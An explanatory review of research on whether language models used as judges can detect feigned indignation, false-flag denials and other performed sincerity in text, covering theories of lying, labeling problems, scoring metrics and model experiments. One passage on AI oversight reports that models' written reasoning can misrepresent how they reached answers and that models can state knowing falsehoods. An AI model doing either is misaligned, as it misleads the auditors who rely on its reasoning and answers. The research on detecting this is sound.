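# Can language models recognize performed sincerity and disguised adversarial framing in text?

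## What is being judged, and how success is measured

Companies and researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to sort complaints, remove abusive posts, grade essays and check the work of other AI systems. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Some of the text it reads contains performed sincerity, the display of a belief, feeling or good intention that the writer does not have but wants readers to take as real. Disguised adversarial framing, which is closely related, presents a hostile or self-serving message as something harmless, such as concern, a question or a neutral report. Research on whether models can detect either one draws on the philosophy of language, the psychology of lying and computer science.

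Take an invented review of a hardware shop:

> I've been a customer here for eleven years and I have never been so disgusted. They KNEW those heaters were dangerous and they sold them to families anyway. I have nothing against the owners. I just think people deserve to know.

The same words could come from a customer whose heater caught fire or from someone who works for a rival shop. In the second case, the disgust is feigned indignation, which is anger or moral outrage put on to seem innocent, credible or on the reader's side. "I have nothing against the owners" is then a false-flag denial, in which a writer with a hostile purpose denies having one, often while posing as a member of the group addressed (here, the shop's loyal customers).

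To judge whether the anger is real, a reader could check sales records, which would show whether the writer ever bought anything. The account's other reviews might also help. The capital letters, precise number of years and disclaimer are weak evidence, because honest angry customers write that way too. A safety report on the heaters would settle less than it seems to, since the heaters could be dangerous even if the anger is fake.

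An LLM judge often gets nothing except the wording. This raises three separate questions: whether the honest and staged versions differ in wording at all, whether a model detects the difference, and whether the display of disgust changes the model's decision. A model might take the anger as real and still reach the right verdict because it based the verdict only on the heaters. It might also label the anger as staged but still be swayed by it.

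### Lying, deceiving and bad faith

Philosophers mostly define lying by what the speaker believes. On the traditional definition (*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not actually have to be false. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall*, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "erroneous lie" and contrasts it with the "erroneous truth" of an honest speaker who has the facts wrong. Checking the facts alone therefore cannot establish whether a speaker is lying or being honest.

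To deceive is to cause a belief on purpose, knowing or believing it to be false. Deception has to succeed to count as deception, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Deception also doesn't require a statement or a falsehood. People can deceive with a question, an exclamation, a silence or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a smiley face posted about news that they are unhappy about. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili describes a student who tries to smear a professor by telling the dean that the professor was sober during yesterday's lecture, which is true and sounds like a neutral report.

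Neither notion quite covers fake anger, because anger is not a belief. Sincerity is the useful idea here. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle observed that each kind of speech act expresses a mental state. A statement expresses a belief, a promise an intention, and an apology regret. The speaker expresses the state even without having it, which is why "I promise to come but I don't intend to" sounds wrong. Searle calls the expressed state the sincerity condition of the act, and an act is insincere when the speaker lacks that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that J. L. Austin had already described a lie as an insincere assertion, just as a promise without the intention is an insincere promise.

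Searle classes "deplore" with "thank" and "apologize" as expressives, which express a feeling about something whose truth the speaker takes for granted. Someone who apologizes for stepping on your toe, for instance, assumes you already know it happened. A writer can therefore feign indignation using only true sentences, so checking the sentences will not expose it. Feigned indignation can also imply an accusation without stating it. For example, "I deplore their hiding the recall notice" presupposes that they hid it.

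Insincerity also comes in degrees. Marsili gives the example of a politician who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. The politician might be certain that it does not, think it probably does not, or have no idea. Marsili proposes that speakers are insincere when they are more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. Insincerity about feelings presumably varies in the same way. A mildly annoyed customer who writes a furious review is exaggerating a real feeling, but a dataset with only two labels has to classify the review as either sincere or insincere.

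The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* also considers a wider sense of insincerity, in which speakers are insincere whenever they use an assertion to mislead, even one they believe. The student believes the remark about the sober professor, so it is insincere only in this wider sense. The same is true of much disguised adversarial framing.

"Bad faith" has no comparably settled definition, but one account of lying comes close. According to the Encyclopedia, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that lying is essentially a breach of faith, because the liar gets the victim to trust them and then exploits that trust. Bad faith in an argument extends this idea to the writer's purposes as well as their beliefs. The writer pretends to want to learn, warn or help, and relies on other people trusting that they do. People can ask a question in bad faith, even though the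 traditional definition doesn't count it as a lie because a question is not a statement.

The traditional definition also requires liars to believe they are addressing a person, which seems odd when the reader is a machine. The Encyclopedia holds that someone who types false answers into a bank's cash machine is lying to people through it. By the same reasoning, a seller who fools an LLM moderator lies to whoever runs the site. Some philosophers would say people can lie to a machine directly.

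### Irony and other open pretense

Marsili also mentions a speaker who remarks "What a lovely day outside!" in pouring rain. The speaker believes the sentence is false, but nobody would call it a lie. Some philosophers say this is because the speaker does not intend to deceive, others because the speaker is not really asserting anything. Either way, the insincerity is overt, meaning the speaker wants the listener to notice it. The rival shop's employee is covertly insincere and fails if anyone notices.

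This difference limits what tests of irony can show. Ironic writers leave clues on purpose, such as exaggeration or an obvious clash with the facts, while covert performers try to leave none. A model that does well on irony can find deliberate clues, but this may be weak evidence that it can detect a covert performer.

The boundary does not always hold, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thief who is asked about the stolen money replies in a mocking tone, "Yeah, right, of course I did." The sentence is true and the irony is open, but listeners who recognize the irony are fooled by it into believing the thief is innocent.

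### Where models do the judging

The simplest task is deciding whether to trust a text, such as a review, an insurance claim or a witness statement. The judge can believe a liar or accuse an honest person, and how serious each mistake is depends on the setting.

Moderation often depends more on why someone says something than on whether it is true. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of social-media conversations involving a chatbot, uses an LLM judge to sort trolling into types. One type is "sealioning", which the judge's instructions describe as disingenuous repeated questioning meant to exhaust the other participants. Any single question in such a thread may be civil, but the questioning is hostile because the person asking does not want an answer.

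In AI oversight, the suspect text is written by a model. Auditors may read a model's written reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer, but that reasoning sometimes doesn't reflect how the model produced the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared ways of detecting such mismatches. An LLM judge performed best, but it did worse when the audited model's answer was wrong, and those are the cases auditors most need to catch.

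Sincerity is also harder to define for a model than for a person. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets intent aside and looks for "knowing falsehoods", final responses that contain a statement the model believes to be false. This still requires establishing what the model believes, which the paper acknowledges is difficult in general. One substitute is evidence from the conversation, such as a tool output that had already given the model the answer.

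Designers of software agents faced a version of this problem earlier. Icard and colleagues recount that one standard language for messages between agents let an agent "inform" another only of what it believed. Outsiders could not check whether an agent followed this rule, because it concerned the agent's private states, and later variants replaced belief with public commitments.

### How anyone knows that the writer was pretending

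To score a judge, researchers need ground truth, which is independent knowledge of whether each writer was sincere. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) surveys 289 reports from 25 years of attempts to detect lies in text by computer, and grades each by how reliably its researchers knew who was lying. The table applies the four main grades to the heater review.

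| Ground truth | Where the label comes from | For the heater review |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A fact that researchers can check, such as the contents of a video the writer watched | Sales and employment records show who the writer is |
| Assigned by instruction | Experimenters tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth | People with no complaint write an angry one on request |
| Inferred from a good proxy | A plausible indirect indicator, such as a court's decision | A tribunal finds that the rival shop paid for reviews |
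| Inferred from readers' impressions | Annotators say what they think | Annotators decide that the anger looks fake |

Only 36 of the reports (12%) used verified ground truth. Another 110 (38%) relied on instruction, and 75 (26%) inferred their labels from good or poor proxies. The rest fell outside these grades.

False-flag denial is testable in principle, because records could show that a claimed identity is false. Records can't show whether somebody was angry, so for feigned indignation the best available label may be whether the writer was told to fake it. That label is imperfect. Loconte and colleagues point to evidence that people told to make up a story borrow from true experiences, and that people telling the truth include false details. A volunteer asked to fake a furious complaint may well think of a real complaint of their own.

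Worse, labels based on readers' impressions cannot test whether a model detects a performance that fooled those readers. Suppose that 100 reviews are staged and annotators spot 20 of them. The other 80 go into the dataset as sincere. A model that detected all 100 would be marked wrong on those 80, while a model that made the same mistakes as the annotators would get full marks. Adding annotators will not help if the performance fools most people, and people are often no better than chance at detecting lies. A score against these labels measures how well a model agrees with readers, which is useful for predicting their reactions but is not the same as how well it detects performed sincerity.

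The type of label also affects the scores that researchers report. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated expected accuracy at 82% with verified labels, 88% with labels assigned by instruction and 77% with labels from a good proxy. They suggest that instructing people to lie or tell the truth may create a clearer difference between the two than exists in everyday life. Their estimate for labels based on readers' impressions is 13%, which is far below chance and not a believable effect size. They acknowledge that the analysis could not separate the effect of these labels from the effect of the source, because almost all the impression-labeled data came from naturally occurring online text. Deception found outside experiments is realistic but usually has inferred labels, while experiments provide firmer labels for lies that participants had little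 reason to tell.

### What existing tests measure instead

Researchers have rarely tested feigned indignation or false-flag denial by name. A limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no benchmark for either, which is only weak evidence that none exists, especially for false claims of identity. Most evidence about them comes from related tasks, some much closer than others.

*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) labels passages that moralize, but not whether the writer felt the indignation expressed. Many of the models it tested applied the label whenever words such as "duty" or "wrong" appeared, even inside a quotation. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) attached emotions to moral claims and measured how much models' ratings changed. Anger pushed the ratings toward condemnation whether or not the claim was reasonable, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated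 unreasonable claims as more acceptable when they were accompanied by remorse. Faked emotion could therefore sway a model's judgment, but the experiment did not vary whether the emotion was real.

The labels in *@GrokSet* look closer to the target, since they record whether the chatbot recognized a troll. But a model assigned them by reading the conversation, so they can't establish with certainty what the supposed trolls wanted. A label marking a missed case of sealioning shows only that a second model interpreted the thread differently from the chatbot.

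Perhaps the most direct hint comes from *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), whose corpus is based on what writers said they believed. The paper sorted the explanations that one Mistral model gave for its mistakes. When the model judged a deceptive text truthful, its most common reasons included an honest tone, expressed emotion and a coherent story, which are all things that someone performing sincerity supplies. This evidence comes from only one model, and a model's explanation may not be the actual cause of its answer.

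### Scoring a judge

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a judge classifies correctly, but it doesn't show whether the judge does better on honest or deceptive texts. Accuracy on truths is the share of honest texts that the judge calls honest, and accuracy on lies is the share of deceptive texts that it calls deceptive. Truth bias is the tendency to call more texts honest than actually are, and lie bias is the opposite. Truth bias is measured as the share of all texts that the judge calls honest. In a balanced test, where half the texts are honest, a share above 0.5 indicates truth bias and a share below 0.5 indicates lie bias.

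In a balanced test these numbers determine one another. Write *T* for accuracy on truths and *L* for accuracy on lies. Each kind of text makes up half the set, so

accuracy = (*T* + *L*) / 2

The judge calls a share *T* of the honest texts honest, and also, wrongly, a share 1 − *L* of the deceptive ones, so

truth bias = (*T* + 1 − *L*) / 2

Adding the two lines gives *T* + 0.5, and subtracting the second from the first gives *L* − 0.5. Rearranged:

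accuracy on truths = accuracy + truth bias − 0.5

accuracy on lies = accuracy − truth bias + 0.5

Two judges could both have an accuracy of 0.55 but make different errors. One calls 75% of texts honest and gets 80% of the truths and 30% of the lies right. The other calls only 25% of texts honest and gets 30% of the truths and 80% of the lies right. A moderator who used the second judge would accuse most of the honest writers of lying, and could not tell this from the accuracy figure.

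Outside the laboratory, deceptive and honest texts seldom appear in equal numbers. When the base rate, the share of texts that are deceptive, is low, even a judge with some skill raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 46% of deceptive texts and 37% of honest ones. Its accuracy on a balanced set would be 54.5%, a little better than chance. But among 1,000 texts of which 50 are deceptive, it would flag 23 deceptive texts and about 352 honest ones.

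| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Honest | about 352 | about 598 | 950 |
| Total | about 375 | about 625 | 1,000 |

Of roughly 375 flags, 23 are right, or about 6%. Since 5% of all the texts are deceptive, the moderator learns almost nothing from a flag. The judge's accuracy on these texts is 62%, while a rule of never flagging anything would score 95% and catch no deceptive texts. The trained classifiers in the review by Loconte and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Where one class made up 90% of the texts, their accuracy averaged 83.6%, which is worse than always guessing the larger class.

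Most of the illustrative judge's flags would be wrong unless it raised far fewer false alarms. Even if it flagged all 50 deceptive texts, only about one flag in eight would be right if it still flagged 37% of the honest ones. For half its flags to be right while it still caught 23 of the 50, it could wrongly flag at most 23 of the 950 honest texts, or 2.4%.

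## Experiments in which models judge human lies

In most lie-detection experiments, researchers collect statements, often half of them lies, and ask judges with no other information to label each one true or false. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, the usual benchmark, put human accuracy at about 54%, where guessing would score 50%. Police officers do not do significantly better, as Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Structured methods, such as scoring a transcript for particular kinds of detail, can reach around 70%, but someone has to conduct a special interview or score each transcript by hand.

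One possible explanation is Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistency, the discovery of a hidden motive or a warning from a third party. This habit is sensible in daily life, where most statements are honest and a few prolific liars tell many of the lies. It is less useful in an experiment where half the statements are lies. Such an experiment also removes evidence and confessions, which Levine considers the two best ways to catch a liar. Judges who believe by default should then get most of the truths right and miss many of the lies.

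Someone skilled at performing sincerity tries not to raise suspicion. In the heater review, the reviewer writes "I have nothing against the owners," denying a motive, the one thing that would have put readers on guard.

### From early chatbots to reasoning models

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with the chatbots of the time on nearly 1,000 judgments. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time and called 59% to 64% of statements true. The chatbots called 67% to 99% of statements true, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless the prompt asked about it.

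*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), which repeated part of the experiment on newer models, gives more detailed figures. With a neutral prompt, the early chatbots together caught about 1% of the lies. A prompt warning that the text might be deceptive raised this to less than 5%. When told that half the statements were lies, they called 67% of statements true and caught 45% of the lies. Markowitz and Hancock suspected that the models had picked up truth bias from the human writing in their training data.

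Barkett and colleagues gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under the same three kinds of prompt, for 4,800 judgments in total. Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, and a non-reasoning model from the same company. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of reviews the model called true.

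| Model | Neutral prompt | "Might be deceptive" | "Half are deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 67.0% / 57.5% | 74.5% / 49.5% | 67.0% / 56.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 54.5% / 94.5% | 55.0% / 93.0% | 62.0% / 85.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.5% / 66.5% | 59.5% / 29.0% | 63.0% / 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5% / 79.5% | 58.5% / 65.5% | 55.5% / 55.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 52.5% / 92.5% | 61.0% / 69.0% | 56.5% / 74.5% |
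| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% / 60.0% | 50.5% / 53.5% | 52.5% / 52.5% |

On average, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews true and the others 71%. The paper suggests that reasoning in steps interrupts a model's tendency to believe by default. Three pairs of models are not much evidence for this, and in the DeepSeek pair the reasoning model, R1, called more reviews true than V3 under every prompt. The models in a pair can also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not have caused the gap.

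The prompt sometimes mattered as much as the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled two-thirds of the reviews true under the neutral prompt but only 29% when the prompt mentioned possible deception. Its accuracy on lies rose from 53% to 80.5%, but its accuracy on truths fell from 86% to 38.5%, so a moderator who adds such a warning could cause the model to label most honest reviews false.

Several fairly advanced models did well on truths and poorly on lies. Averaged over the three prompts, GPT-4.1 recognized 98% of the honest reviews and 16% of the fake ones. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 7% of the fakes under the neutral prompt and 32% when told that half were fake. Barkett and colleagues call this pattern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. That explanation seems doubtful, because the prompts expressed no opinion for the model to agree with and truth bias alone would produce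 the same numbers.

The hotel reviews have been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training. The paper acknowledges this but assumes, without testing, that the effect is negligible.

### Giving the model examples

A model might do better if it first saw some labeled truths and lies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried this with three kinds of text:

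- 121 transcripts of courtroom testimony, with labels based on the outcome of the trial
- 320 transcripts from the Miami University Deception Detection Database, in which people talk truthfully or falsely about someone they like or dislike
- 1,600 hotel reviews from the collection that Barkett and colleagues sampled

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest of the three language models tested on text. "Similar examples" are labeled texts that a search program picked because they resembled the text being judged.

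| | Trial testimony | Statements about friends | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67.6% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Random examples | 71.7% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Similar examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |

The figures for the rows with examples are slightly inflated because the researchers tried between two and ten examples and reported the best result. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, showed roughly the same pattern, with mostly lower figures.

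The result of nearly 80% on trial testimony comes from only 121 clips. A guilty verdict is also an imperfect sign that a particular statement was a lie. If clips from the same trial were among both the examples and the texts being judged, an example could have revealed the verdict.

On hotel reviews, similar examples probably helped because a model could do fairly well by copying the most common label among them, which has little to do with recognizing lies. When the program searched for the ten reviews most like a given fake, about seven were also fakes. The fakes came from paid writers and the honest reviews from travel websites, so the two groups may differ in style for reasons other than honesty. When Miah and colleagues used phone reviews whose honest and deceptive writers all owned the phone, examples barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy (64.2% without and 64.4% with).

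The statements about friends are the closest of the three to performed sincerity, because the liars fake a feeling. GPT-4o stayed close to chance on them even when given examples. Human observers who watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. The models often took strong emotion as a sign of honesty, but it was not a reliable one. In one trial transcript labeled deceptive, a defendant speaks of being "truly sorry", and the model took this as genuine sorrow. In the statements about friends, models often made the opposite mistake and treated real affection as fake. One speaker honestly described a best friend as the sweetest person in the world, and the model called the superlatives a sign of deception.

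Relying on specific detail caused similar errors, since a fake reviewer can invent details and an honest customer may leave them out. In a sample of 86 hotel reviews where Llama's explanation mentioned specificity, the model judged 19 honest because they were detailed, but 7 of those were fake. It judged the other 67 fake because they lacked detail, but 13 of those were honest.

These explanations may be rationalizations, because the models wrote them after giving the label. Asking Llama and Gemma to reason first mostly made them less accurate. On trial testimony, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 58.1%. Llama and Gemma are small models without the training that reasoning models receive, so this result does not contradict o3's advantage over GPT-4.1.

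### Seven theories of deception

Models may lack a good account of what lies look like. Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed many theories, and Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested seven of them in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. They asked a leading proponent of each theory for up to ten of its most important works, and chose the works themselves where nobody was available. They divided the resulting 50 sources into 5,808 short passages. For each statement, a search program found the six most relevant passages from one theory and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

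Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged 700 statements, including hotel reviews, statements about friends, trial testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each model judged every statement under each of seven theories, once with the passages and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. The prompts without passages still stated the theory's core principles, so the experiment shows only that adding the passages did not help. It does not test whether the theory itself helps.

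The choice of theory, on the other hand, changed the judgments a great deal. The table combines both versions of the prompt.

| Theory | Central idea | Judged true | Accuracy | Truths right | Lies right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | Honest people give details that others could check | 32.2% | 55.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are more detailed and less tidy | 46.9% | 58.8% | 54.8% | 64.6% |
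| Leakage | Hidden emotions show in the face and behavior | 55.7% | 53.2% | 57.6% | 46.9% |
| Four-factor theory | Arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control produce cues | 58.3% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 43.8% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars manage information and adapt as a conversation unfolds | 58.9% | 50.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars covertly break the norms of conversation, mostly by omission | 68.2% | 52.7% | 67.6% | 31.0% |
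| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and listeners believe them | 88.1% | 57.9% | 88.7% | 12.8% |

The share of statements judged true varies by 56 percentage points, but accuracy varies by only eight. Even that eight-point difference should be interpreted cautiously, because 416 of the 700 statements (59.4%) were true. A judge that called everything true would have beaten the average accuracy under all seven theories. This imbalance explains some of truth-default theory's relatively high accuracy. Levine, who developed that theory, is one of the paper's two authors, but did not help build the retrieval systems or calculate the results.

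We can see what the theories changed by considering a model that scores each text for how honest it seems and calls the text true if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model accept more honest texts but also more lies, and raising it makes the model accept fewer of both. Neither change affects the scores, so the model gets no better at telling honest texts from deceptive ones. To improve, it would have to give honest texts higher scores relative to deceptive ones.

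Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, separates these two things. Its standard measure of discrimination is *d*′ ("d prime"). With *T* and *L* again standing for accuracy on truths and on lies,

*d*′ = *z*(*T*) − *z*(1 − *L*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d*′ of 0 means that the judge calls honest and deceptive texts true equally often. A *d*′ of 1 would give about 69% accuracy on a balanced test if the threshold were in the best place. The measure assumes that the scores for both kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true.

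The published results are detailed enough to calculate *d*′ for the hotel reviews, half of which were fake. These figures are for the prompts without passages.

| Theory | Judged true | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 50.4% | 70.6% | 1.1 |
| Verifiability approach | 57.1% | 71.9% | 1.2 |
| Four-factor theory | 82.8% | 60.5% | 0.9 |
| Leakage | 83.0% | 63.0% | 1.2 |
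| Interpersonal deception theory | 91.6% | 57.4% | 1.3 |
| Information manipulation theory | 92.4% | 56.4% | 1.2 |
| Truth-default theory | 98.1% | 51.6% | 1.0 |

The verifiability approach gives much higher accuracy than truth-default theory, but *d*′ is about the same for both and shows no trend as the share of reviews judged true rises from 50% to 98%. The models could separate honest from fake hotel reviews moderately well under every theory, but most of the theories led them to set a poor threshold between the two. The small differences in *d*′ don't mean much, particularly near the extremes. Under truth-default theory, for instance, the models judged an honest review fake only once in 400 judgments, and one or two more such errors would noticeably lower *d*′.

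The results for statements about friends also fit a moved threshold, but the models could barely tell true statements from false ones. The value of *d*′ was about 0.1 both under truth-default theory, where models called 91% of statements true, and under details and complications, where they called 41% true. Trial testimony fits only partly, because *d*′ was about 0.7 under truth-default theory and 0.3 under details and complications. A theory may therefore sometimes make discrimination worse, though each trial figure comes from only 121 transcripts.

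Markowitz and Levine reach much the same conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a theory gave the models a rule for judging a message without giving them more diagnostic information about it. They also note that several of the theories concern faces, voices or live interaction, which transcripts mostly leave out. A poor result here is therefore weak evidence against those theories.

The same calculation gives no clear sign that the reasoning model o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at telling genuine reviews from fakes. Averaged over the three prompts that Barkett and colleagues used, *d*′ is about 1 for both models. GPT-4.1 missed most of the fakes because it accepted nearly every review. With only 100 reviews of each kind, though, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference between the models.

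The threshold still matters to someone using an LLM judge. A site operator who wants to avoid accusing honest customers might prefer a judge with a strong truth bias, while an investigator who will check every flag might prefer the opposite. But moving the threshold by rewriting the prompt reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

### Comparing speakers with themselves

In a blog post, the pseudonymous writer philosophybear claims much better results, with up to 94% accuracy on the Miami statements. Each of the database's 80 speakers makes a true and a false claim to like someone, and a true and a false claim to dislike someone.

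A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. philosophybear took activations from the middle layer of Ministral-3-8B, a small model, and averaged them over each statement, rather than asking the model for its opinion. A simple statistical classifier, or probe, then learned to separate lies from truths using these averages, with separate probes for claims of liking and disliking. Each test used speakers whose statements were not in the probe's training data.

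| What the judge received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Probe: one statement | 238 of 318 (74.8%) |
| Probe: two statements by one speaker, one of them a lie | 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%) |
| Probe: the same, plus the speaker's other two statements with labels | 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, asked directly about the two statements | 110 of 159 pairs (69.2%) |

Choosing the lie from a pair is easier than judging one statement, because the judge knows exactly one of the two is false. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with 74.8% accuracy on single statements should get about 83% of pairs right even if the two statements come from different people. Most of the rise to 87.4% could come from this change of task. The rest may come from comparing two statements by the same speaker, which removes differences in how people normally talk.

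The 94% figure depends on even more help. The probe received one known truth and one known lie by the same speaker, of the opposite kind to the pair it was judging. For the heater review, the equivalent would be having an honest and a fake review by the same customer, and knowing that one of two further reviews was fake. philosophybear argues that investigators could often obtain such material. Police may have it for a suspect they have interviewed at length, but a moderator looking at a new account rarely will.

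The labels could also have leaked the answer, because each speaker makes one true and one false statement about the same person. If the probe could tell that the speaker was lying about disliking Bob, it could infer that the statement about liking Bob was true. philosophybear tried using the activations to match statements about the same person and did no better than chance, succeeding for 21 of 79 speakers when chance would give about 26. philosophybear still treats the 94% result as provisional.

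Even if the result holds up, the probe does not seem to detect lying as such. A probe trained on claims of liking did worse than chance on claims of disliking. This makes sense if it measures how warmly the speaker feels. From warmest to coldest, the statements ran:

1. Real liking
2. Pretended liking
3. Pretended dislike
4. Real dislike

False claims to like someone are colder than true ones, while false claims to dislike someone are warmer than true ones. A probe that has learned "colder means lying" will therefore get the claims of dislike backward. On this account, the speakers' real feelings leaked into their words, and their performances fell slightly short of sincere statements.

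That is encouraging for detecting feigned emotion, but the setting is unusually favorable. The speakers all discussed the same narrow topic, and the experimenters told them when to lie. Even a word-counting method that used no language model got 85.4% of pairs right when it had the speaker's other labeled statements. The post includes instructions for repeating the work, but a limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no independent replication.

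ChatGPT 5.6 Sol was a frontier reasoning model when philosophybear tested it, and its result seems to be the most recent for such a model on this kind of task. Its 69.2% on pairs corresponds to roughly 64% on single statements, under the same assumptions as before. This would be well above the 52% that GPT-4o scored without examples. It is well below the probe's score, even though the probe used a far smaller model. For these statements at least, the wording contains a signal that a model can represent internally, but that a much more capable model did not fully use when asked for a verdict.

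### What people do with a model's accusation

In many settings, a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's verdict. Loconte and colleagues studied this with 373 participants and an invented AI lie detector. Each participant read ten statements about past events, such as a car accident or a missed deadline at work, half of which contained lies. A slider from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful) showed the AI's supposed judgment and confidence, and participants then set their own slider. Some were told that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and the judgments they saw were correct at the stated rate.

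Participants were especially resistant to accusations. They moved an average of 19 points toward "truthful" when the AI called a statement deceptive, but only 5 points toward "deceptive" when it called a statement truthful. The more confident an accusation was, the further they moved away from it. Knowing that the AI was accurate reduced this resistance only slightly. The average shift away from an accusation was 17 points for the model with 89% accuracy and 22 points for the model with 54% accuracy.

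This may be partly arithmetic, since an extreme judgment leaves more room to move toward the middle. But arithmetic cannot fully explain it, because the size of participants' corrections grew with confidence when the AI made an accusation but not when it called a statement truthful.

Participants had good reason to doubt a confident accusation from the 54% model, but they would have judged more accurately by trusting the 89% model. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge rates a random truth as more honest than a random lie. The 89% model scored 0.90 alone, while participants who saw its judgments scored 0.76. Participants who saw the 54% model's judgments scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the model's own 0.54.

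The experiment also assigned confidence at random, so confident accusations were no more likely to be right than hesitant ones. Participants lost accuracy by overruling a good detector, but its confidence could not have helped them decide which accusations to trust. People might respond differently to a real detector whose confidence scores reflected its accuracy.

Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants who thought that they or people in general were better than the AI tended to follow its judgments less, although the correlations were modest. The other explanation, from truth-default theory, is that people assume others are honest and know that a false accusation has social consequences. The participants faced no such consequences, and nothing happened to the people they accused.

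The paper describes an earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which a trained classifier was right 69% of the time. Accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule the classifier's judgments. Human review is therefore not a dependable safeguard against a model judge's mistakes, and it can add new ones.

However, people sometimes accept an algorithm's accusations. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues found in 2024 that participants who chose to see an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than participants who were shown the verdict automatically. Moderators and investigators who seek out an LLM's judgment may be more like the participants who chose to see the verdict.

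## Whether lies leave traces in wording

When a judge scores badly on a lie-detection test, it may have read poorly, or the texts may have contained no signs of lying. Comparing the judge with a perfect reader helps separate these explanations. The perfect reader knows exactly how often honest and dishonest writers produce every possible text, but knows nothing else about the writer. For example, if the phrase "never been so disgusted" appears in 30% of staged complaints and 20% of honest ones, and the two kinds differ in no other way, the perfect reader calls complaints with the phrase staged and all the others honest. This correctly labels 30% of the staged complaints and 80% of the honest ones, which gives 55% accuracy on a balanced set, the highest any judge could reach from the wording alone.

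More generally, write *h*(*t*) for the share of honest writers who produce a text *t*, and *s*(*t*) for the share of dishonest writers who do. The perfect reader chooses whichever is larger for each text, so on a balanced set

best possible accuracy = ½ × the sum, over all texts, of the larger of *h*(*t*) and *s*(*t*)

If the two groups write the same things equally often, the sum is 1 and the limit is 50%. If they never write the same thing, the sum is 2 and the limit is 100%.

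Nobody can measure these shares for real writing, so researchers can only set a lower bound on the limit. If a classifier works on new texts, the limit is at least as high as its score, provided it detected lying and not some accident of how the dataset was made. Failure is much weaker evidence about the limit, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Why lying might change the wording

Psychologists have several reasons to expect true and false accounts to differ in wording. According to the theory of reality monitoring, people who lived through an event remember what they saw and heard, and where and when it happened, so their accounts should contain more of this detail than invented ones. The verifiability approach predicts that liars will avoid details that someone could check, such as names and places.

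According to cognitive load theory, lying takes more mental effort because liars have to suppress the truth, invent an alternative and keep it consistent. Their accounts should therefore be shorter and simpler, with fewer words like "but" and "except" that draw distinctions. Liars may also distance themselves from what they say by using "I" less and "they" more.

The heater review shows how hard these ideas are to apply. It uses "I" four times in four sentences, which counts toward honesty on the distancing account. But it also accuses a "they" and contains two negations ("never" and "nothing"), which count toward deception. Eleven years as a customer is a specific detail, but readers can't check it. The review is short and simple, like most reviews.

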